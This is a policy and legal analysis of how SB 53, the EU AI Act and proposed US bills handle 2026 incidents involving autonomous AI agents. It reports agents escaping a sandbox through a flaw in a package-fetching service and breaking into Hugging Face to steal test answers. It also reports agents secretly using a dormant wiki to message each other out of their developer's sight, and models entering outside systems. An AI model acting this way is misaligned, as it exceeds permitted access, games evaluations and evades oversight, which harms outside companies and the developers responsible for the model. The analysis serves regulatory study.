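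The measurements are more useful for comparing models. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in their estimates are highly correlated across models. If the suite contains easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which is why they trust the trend more than any single value. Much of that shared error should cancel out when a regulator tests two models on the same tasks under the same rules. This suits the EU's test, because a model meets it by matching the most advanced models, not by reaching a fixed number of hours. Comparing models won't remove errors that differ between them, such as those caused by different rates of cheating, and it works badly if both models are near the limit of what the suite can measure.

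That makes autonomy a reasonable criterion to weigh with others, as long as officials see the intervals and test conditions as well as the headline figure. They would also need better access than outside evaluators get now. OpenAI could have legally blocked METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The AI Office can demand such evidence, although METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

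Weighing also requires authority, which the Commission has and officials in the three states lack. To use autonomy as a criterion for coverage without granting that authority, those states would have to write a threshold into their statutes, and current measurements support that use least.

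## How the laws applied to the autonomous AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. They had clearly acted on their own, and no time horizon measurement was needed to establish it, so the breach is a test of how the laws apply when measuring autonomy isn't a problem. OpenAI was also clearly covered, because it publishes a framework under California's law and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The open question was whether California's or the EU's law required it to report what had happened.

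### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out through an unknown flaw in that service and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the attack began on 9 July and that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

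Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, shut it down by itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI, which had the reporting duties, did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had run on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

### The four kinds of incident in SB 53

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If OpenAI discovered its role on 21 July, the 15-day deadline for reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services would have been 5 August.

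The duty applies only to a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois define the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, compares the breach with all four kinds of incident in that definition.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injury |
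| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

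Loss of control must be reported by itself only if it injures someone. If an agent escaped and destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone, the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and the loss-of-control category does not cover property damage. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

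Arnold and Llerena find every part of the deception category open to argument. The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deceiving the developer. But getting round a restriction doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and public accounts don't reveal whether they tried to hide what they did. Their use of stolen credentials was more clearly deceptive, but it deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

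Under SB 53, the deception must also happen outside a test designed to make the model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

They expect "materially increased catastrophic risk" to be the hardest part to establish. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a billion-dollar disaster, and most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the potential damage to some extent. But the legal test is risk rather than harm, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control. OpenAI's agents seem to have done both, against a real company. How much that increases the risk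 depends partly on how hard it was to escape the sandbox and to stop the agents, and the public knew little about either in July.

California took the narrower view, saying that the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, likewise told Fortune (2026) in September that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover OpenAI's incidents.

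On the public facts, the state's conclusion is defensible, mainly because nobody has shown that the models deceived OpenAI. That doesn't prove they didn't, and the state's view doesn't bind a court. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report and holds most of the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that this is backwards, because authorities often need the report to find out whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous.

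SB 53 lets members of the public use the state's reporting channel, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. It would have struggled to explain why the incident qualified, since it couldn't see what the agents had done inside OpenAI's network. Even a report from OpenAI might have revealed little, because the statute requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

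Two other sets of breaches fit the deception category even less well. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had left these tests connected to the internet, and that Claude got in through weak passwords or access points with no password. The models didn't have to break out of a sandbox. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems by guessing credentials it believed were within the scope of its test. If that account is right, the model misunderstood the limits of its task, which is hard to describe as deceiving Google.

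The same attack on an outside company could therefore be reportable or not depending on how the model got out. That is relevant to the model's character, but the harm to the company is much the same either way.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so providers have one less reason not to report.

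Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's. One death is enough, as is serious property damage, with no minimum in euros. The definition applies regardless of whether the model deceived anyone or a person was supervising it. The $900 million loss of data would probably qualify, if data counts as property.

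The Hugging Face breach still doesn't fit the list neatly. Nobody was hurt, and the victim contained the intrusion by itself, so it hardly looks like an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The other two outcomes depend on the details. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so access to people's personal data might be enough, but KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. The act also doesn't explain how much property damage counts as "serious" harm.

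The Code of Practice gives a clearer answer, because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the breach fits fairly well. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the reporting deadlines as five days for these breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the Code can't enlarge the act's definition, so a court deciding whether a company had to report a breach would have to return to the four outcomes in Article 3(49).

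OpenAI didn't make that argument. It reported the breach to the AI Office, and the Commission said OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed it before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the act, but that future incidents may not be.

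In an earlier incident, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so the incident has no obvious reporting category or deadline (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI treated it as a case of misalignment, meaning that its models behaved in ways it hadn't intended, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident. The company said publicly that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026).

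Agents that exchange messages for two months on a site their developer isn't watching are acting very autonomously. They may also come closer to subverting a developer's monitoring, as SB 53 describes it, than agents that break through a sandbox. But a duty to report the incident would still depend on deception and a higher catastrophic risk in California, and on harm in the EU. Neither law requires a report merely because a model has acted for a long time without direction or approval.

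### What outsiders found

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesman had confirmed receiving an incident report but wouldn't say when it had arrived. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks, in which the spokesman warned that incident reports are more than a "tick-box" exercise. If OpenAI did file a report, its date matters because the incident happened in the spring and the act requires reporting without undue delay.

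The record is clearer for RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

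Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply with EU rules. That reading is plausible, but it depends on facts still in dispute. If the agents only downloaded public files, it's hard to call that a serious incident under Article 3(49). An attempted attack that did no damage might not qualify either, since the definition requires a harmful outcome. Euractiv notes that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

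| Incident | When it became public | How it came to light | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 16 July | Hugging Face detected it | Yes |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed its past tests | Briefed the Commission; a formal report is unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Late August | Outside researchers found it | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | September | Outside researchers found it | No formal report as of 18 September |
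| Google, three companies | 18 September | Google disclosed it | Not known |

In all three OpenAI incidents, someone outside the company disclosed what had happened before OpenAI did. A reporting duty has little effect if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, and even less if the developer notices it but decides it isn't reportable. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

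In July, KQED described OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, but warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had failures they hadn't disclosed. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, also told the AI Act's scientific panel about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

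Nobody can calculate a reliable breach rate from this record. Anthropic reviewed 140,000 old test runs and found three breaches, or about one in 47,000. But most of those runs may have had no route to the internet, and reviewers find only what they know to look for, so the rate among connected runs could be far higher. Nor can anyone use the record to rank companies, because a company that never reviewed its old tests would have no breaches to disclose.

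A few cases, even unrepresentative ones, are enough for some narrower conclusions. One breach shows that a model can attack an outside company without anyone asking it to, and one disputed report is enough to show that a statute is unclear.

The incidents, however, are weak evidence for choosing between compute and autonomy as a coverage test. They all involve large developers, which run enormous numbers of tests, employ people to investigate them and attract outside researchers. Their incidents are therefore more likely to be discovered, so the pattern doesn't show that compute thresholds are already catching the dangerous models. If the start-up's day-long agent took over a wiki, few people would be watching, and the company would probably have no duty to report it. The best-documented case is also less informative about how often agents misbehave when customers use them, because developers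 had weakened the safeguards.

### Models that aren't on the market

OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. The lack of a release may matter a great deal in the EU, but it doesn't help OpenAI in California, because SB 53 covers frontier models from the start of training and specifically addresses internal use.

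Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the act's reach because of this exclusion. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the act as product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market". The AI Office now has to apply it to models that reached real systems before any such event.

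The Commission has defended its authority in at least three ways. It told Soares in September that providers' duties to manage systemic risks, including loss of control, apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the large pre-training run. In October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express. Another Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, was more cautious, saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model had left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

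These positions would lead to different results if a model escaped its sandbox twice and engineers caught it each time before it reached the internet. If the duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, the AI Office could ask why the second escape happened. Under the official's position, it would have to wait until the model got out and affected someone, when it would be too late for better containment to prevent that harm.

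The act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and the mention of development would be odd if everything before release were exempt. But the article could be read as covering only models that eventually reach the market. Providers would then have to answer for how they developed those models, but the act would not cover models that never reach the market.

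The Commission could also rely on Recital 97. Under that recital, the duties don't apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, and if this use doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into a company and reads personal data arguably does affect those rights. But a recital can't override Article 2(8), and that article's exemption doesn't depend on what happens to outsiders.

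Article 2(8) itself also limits the exclusion, which doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx points out. It would be a stretch to say that an escape turned a sandbox test into a real-world one, though that reading would help the Commission. The act defines real-world testing as something a provider arranges to gather data about a system, whereas the escape was an accident and OpenAI had tried to prevent contact with the real world.

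The Commission's easiest argument may be that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI distinguished Sol from the "pre-release" model, and if Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI clearly had duties as its provider. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol without its usual filters alongside an unreleased model, which isn't how it offered Sol to customers. That seems a weaker defence than arguing that the law didn't apply to the model at all. But this approach would make the AI Office's authority depend on which models were in a test, and the next escape might involve only unreleased ones.

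Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. Benifei has also told Soares that the AI Office has strong powers, including access to models, independent evaluations and recalls. But he described the power to restrict or recall as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market", so he can consistently believe that the office has strong powers and that they start too late.

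A recall would do little about an unreleased model anyway. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggests that regulators could clarify which precautions they may require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. That would address the cause of these breaches more directly, but only if the AI Office has authority over the testing phase.

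### The enforcement record

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and it sent its first requests for information later in August. If the answers are insufficient, the office can do its own evaluation of a model under Article 92, according to Mondaq.

Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, but she didn't name the companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient before sending requests. Constantin had not independently verified this. It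 is unclear whether these requests were new or the ones from August, which covered the same topics.

The legal form of the requests isn't public, and Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had neither found a breach of the act nor imposed a penalty. Little seems to have changed publicly by late November. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A few months is not long for such an investigation, especially when the first dispute may be about whether the law applies.

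The dates would complicate any fine. The reporting duty already applied in May and July, but the Commission couldn't fine model providers until August. The Commission might argue that a company that still hasn't filed a required report is in continuing breach. OpenAI would surely object to a penalty for anything it did before 2 August.

The office also has few people for the work. It had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express. Its evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Even a larger staff would need access to the models, and the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders.

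Less is on record in California. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework promised. The coding model had reached the company's "high" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". No penalty seems to have followed. The allegation is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. In the Hugging Face case, the Attorney General could likewise ask whether OpenAI followed its published framework when it ran the test.

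Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law. By September, he was telling Pho that California should have kept his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. By then, OpenAI had asked the state to widen SB 53.

The EU's reluctance may be political as well as legal. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, given how much Europe depends on US technology.

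## What each approach leaves ungoverned and how proposals would close the gaps

The breaches of 2026 were simple in one respect. A single large company had trained the models, run the tests and kept the records, so it was at least clear whom to ask. Agents can also cause harm for which several companies share responsibility, or spread the damage over many victims. Four invented cases test how the laws handle this:

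- A fraudster sets up an agent that steals $5 million from each of 400 companies over six months, unsupervised, for a total of $2 billion.
- A software company with 20 employees builds a payments agent on another developer's model and lets it run customers' bank accounts without approval. The agent misreads an instruction and sends $30 million to the wrong people.
- Three agents, each built on a different developer's model, attack a payment network together while no person is watching. One finds a flaw, another writes the code and the last one runs it, causing $1.5 billion in damage.
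- A ten-person company downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy), fine-tunes it to work alone for days and publishes the result. A stranger's copy breaks into a manufacturer and destroys $40 million of data.

We assume that the open-weight model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that the others took 2 × 10^26 each, and that large developers offer all of them in the EU.

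| Case | Is the model covered? | Does the conduct count? | Who owes a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 thefts | EU: yes. States: yes | EU: probably. States: only if the thefts are a "single incident" | The model's developer |
| Payments agent | EU: yes. States: yes | EU: probably, as serious harm to property. States: no | The model's developer; in the EU, also the agent's builder if the use is high-risk |
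| Three-model attack | EU: yes. States: yes | EU: probably. States: yes, but perhaps not for all three models | Each developer, for its own model |
| Fine-tuned copy | EU: the original is; the copy is doubtful. States: no | EU: probably. States: no | EU: mainly the original provider. States: nobody |

### Damage in many small pieces

Under the state laws, each theft is a listed crime committed without human oversight. But each is worth only 0.5% of the billion-dollar minimum, so the thefts count only if a court treats them as a single incident. That is more likely here because one person launched them all. If the court treats them as 400 separate incidents, the developer didn't have to assess this risk and doesn't have to report the thefts. The loss-of-control clause doesn't cover them either, because the agent did what its user wanted.

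EU law deals with this case better. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", as the European Commission quotes it, which fits an agent that repeats one theft 400 times. The provider would probably also have to report the thefts as serious incidents, although a lawyer might argue that theft doesn't harm the money taken. But the provider may not find out about the thefts, because the victims will call their banks and the police, and may never learn which model the thief used.

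California could fix its definition by restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft of SB 53. The 201st theft would then take the total past $1 billion. The strongest objection is that a popular model might pass $1 billion through ordinary fraud. If 100,000 people each lose $11,000 to scams written with the same chatbot, the total is $1.1 billion, but few people would call that the kind of catastrophe SB 53 addresses. A "course of conduct" normally requires some connection between the acts, which should exclude unrelated scammers.

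The main federal bill on these risks, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), wouldn't close the gap either, because it keeps the phrase "single incident" and the same minimum amounts of harm.

### An agent on someone else's model

The software company made the payments agent dangerous by connecting it to the bank accounts and removing the approval step. But the company didn't train a model, so it isn't a frontier developer in any of the three states. The model's developer has duties in those states, but only for catastrophic risks, and a misdirected $30 million payment is neither a listed crime nor close to the minimum loss.

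The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines divide responsibility similarly. The company that makes a model available in the EU is the model's provider, and the company that builds a system on it may be the system's provider, with separate duties. But if the developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded any use on the EU market, a customer who brings it in anyway becomes the model's provider. A company with 20 employees could then be responsible for evaluating a systemic-risk model that it can't inspect.

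The system duties are substantial only for high-risk uses, such as hiring, deciding on individuals' credit or keeping critical infrastructure safe. If the company's agent screened job applicants, the company would have to manage the agent's risks, keep logs and design the agent so that people could oversee it. The employer would have to assign competent people to oversee it. But paying invoices probably isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

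Product liability fills a different part of the gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective agent would have to prove that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover property or data used exclusively for professional purposes, so the companies in these four cases would have to rely on contracts and national law. Liability also applies only after the harm and doesn't require anyone to test the agent first.

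The obvious proposal is to regulate deployments. The argument for this is especially strong for agents, because whoever deploys an agent chooses its tools and permissions and can usually see what it does. Unlike a rule based on training compute, a deployment rule also takes effect when someone removes an approval step. A legislature could keep the rule narrow by covering only agents that can, say, move more than $1 million without approval.

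The FRONTIER Act would leave this to the states. Section 9 lets them regulate deployers and users as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over how they build, test or release models. A state could therefore require human approval for large payments, but couldn't require the developer to train the model to ask for it.

The strongest objection to deployment rules is that the deployers who would have to follow them know least about the model. The software company can cap payments, but it can't easily find out whether the model will misbehave in rare situations. There are also far more deployers than frontier developers, and the AI Office doesn't have enough staff even to oversee the developers. These problems seem to me a reason to add deployment rules to developers' duties rather than go without deployment rules.

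### Several models at once

The three-model attack easily satisfies parts of the states' definition because it caused $1.5 billion in damage without human oversight. One agent checking another's work doesn't count as human oversight. A developer whose model materially contributed can't avoid responsibility just by blaming the other two models.

It is less clear which models engaged in a cyberattack. The agent that ran the code did, but the agent that found the flaw may have done only routine security research, and its developer could argue that the cyberattack came later. A court might find that the three agents took part in one operation, although the statutes don't address joint conduct by models.

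The gap is wider before the attack. If none of the three models could have carried it out alone, each developer could test its own model honestly and find a low risk, and no state law requires it to test the model together with a competitor's. The EU Code requires a provider to consider interactions with other AI, but the provider may not know much about what a competitor's next model can do. Similarly, the deception category in the states' incident rules covers a model that deceives its own developer, but not one that helps a competitor's model deceive that competitor.

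Afterwards, each of the three developers would hold a third of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would at least bring their accounts together by requiring every frontier developer to report to one official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. After an incident, the Under Secretary could also require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment from a licensed outside organisation.

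But those accounts could be very short, because the bill requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary asks for more by regulation. The outside assessor would have access to one developer's files, so somebody would still have to combine three assessments. House members have meanwhile launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that would assess the causes of incidents through members' contacts. These contacts are useful but don't oblige a company to hand over its logs.

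### Fine-tuned and open-weight models

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they do if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

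For the open-weight model in the example, a third is 10^25 operations. If the ten-person company used 10^23 operations for fine-tuning, it reached one hundredth of the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it.

If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model was trained with and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of the legal one, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. Oddly, for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows the total can use up to about 6.7 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, which is 20 times the limit for a modifier who has no way of knowing.

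If a modification crosses the threshold and the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties cover only the modification, so the modifier might just add a few pages to the existing documentation.

Training compute is a poor guide to changes in autonomy, though, because a modest amount of fine-tuning on long tasks could make a model much more persistent. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the ten-person company had changed the model significantly. The company could reply that the guidelines expressly allow exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 threshold that identifies general-purpose models, but that the passage on modifiers doesn't.

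The same argument would matter if the Commission wanted to designate the fine-tuned copy under Annex XIII, because a designation needs a provider to carry the duties. Evidence that fine-tuning had made the model autonomous enough to designate would presumably also show a significant change in its capabilities, which would make the company its provider. Nobody seems to have tested this reasoning yet.

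Otherwise the original provider is the only company with systemic-risk duties. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones. It can do so before release, for example by checking how easily the model learns to work unsupervised, but it can't recall copies after release. The website hosting the fine-tuned model isn't the provider either, because under the guidelines hosting a model for its developer doesn't make the host its provider.

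SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company can't stay below it by training in stages. The rule is harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither company used that much itself.

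If the first company's total counts toward the second's, the second company is a frontier developer. That reading would also cover a student who briefly fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which the Legislature can't have wanted. A court would more likely count the computing power each company used itself. The ten-person company is not a frontier developer on either reading, because even the combined total for its model is only 3.01 × 10^25 operations.

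Section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict, by order, a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would extend to any model made by modifying that model's weights, including by fine-tuning or merging. It would also extend to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs, even if training them took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

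Under the bill, the order would bind the frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A small company that downloaded the weights months ago and has never had contact with the developer doesn't obviously fall into any of these groups, so the order might not bind the company even though it would cover the company's model. The order also couldn't start with the open-weight model in the example, which is too small to be a frontier model.

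The Commission could instead lower its one-third threshold, or drop it for modifications that make a model more autonomous. This wouldn't need new legislation, because the threshold is in the Commission's own guidelines. But a ten-person company that fine-tuned a systemic-risk model could then owe the same kinds of duties as OpenAI, and many small companies would stop publishing their work. A duty only to report serious incidents would be easier to justify, but it would probably require amending the act.

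### Reporting a loss of control before anyone is hurt

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable even when it causes no harm. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control of such model" without SB 53's requirement of death or bodily injury. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also lists it without any condition. The bill removes the injury requirement for stolen or altered model weights too. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

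The deception category still excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but the loss-of-control category has no exclusion for tests. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach because its agents escaped the sandbox, whether or not they had deceived the company.

The strongest objection is that the bill doesn't define loss of control. An agent that escapes its sandbox presumably qualifies. An agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds might, and so might Google's model, which guessed passwords because it misunderstood the limits of its test. If companies report every such case, the important reports will be hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a commentary on plans for a federal framework, warns that metrics for loss of control don't yet exist. That is a serious problem for a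 rule based on degrees of control, but less so for incident reports, because engineers can recognise an escape without a metric and the Under Secretary could publish examples.

The bill also narrows another gap. Its weapons clause, which has no autonomy condition, covers assistance with a "cyber weapon" as well as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, provided the assistance isn't publicly available. The federal definition of catastrophic risk could therefore cover the attack on the freight companies, in which the contractor approved every command, even though the states' definition probably excludes it. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and developers will worry that ordinary help with finding software flaws could count.

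OpenAI's request to California is narrower. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state in August 2026 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models couldn't get around internal controls.

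This describes the Hugging Face breach closely but other incidents less well. The dormant German wiki probably held no confidential information, so two months of unsupervised messages there might not qualify. The quoted request also refers to monitoring without making clear what a developer would have to report. Critics questioned OpenAI's motive, though that matters less than the wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Business Insider journalist's view that OpenAI gets to advertise how frighteningly good its models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, mocked parts of its statement but welcomed the request, because policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release.

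OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. It is unclear whether any law signed that autumn changed SB 53's definitions. In November, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve, which suggests that the Legislature hadn't dealt with the problem.

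The Carnegie report also recommends a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces their successors. This case matters to the debate over autonomy because humans could stop directing the research while the agents work entirely inside the developer's offices and harm nobody. SB 53 covers internal use, but only through the definition of catastrophic risk. The proposal is again difficult to apply because of measurement, as the Institute for Security and Technology lists metrics for recursive self-improvement among the missing tools. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

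A rival federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make the testing problem worse. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

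### Covering the developer instead of the model

A law can also base coverage on the company. The argument for this is that danger comes from a developer's whole operation, including unreleased models, experiments and the agents that work on its own code. If coverage depends on spending, a company can't avoid duties by distilling a large model into one just below the compute threshold. Spending is also easy to predict and doesn't change with the scaffold. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says that tying coverage to large research investments spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

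Several federal proposals move partly in this direction. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes one of them, a private draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on a framework the company published in June.

| Proposal | Test for the model or system | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic reports | More than 10^26 operations | None |
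| FRONTIER Act, safety framework and yearly audit | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment by a licensed organisation | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million in computing | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |
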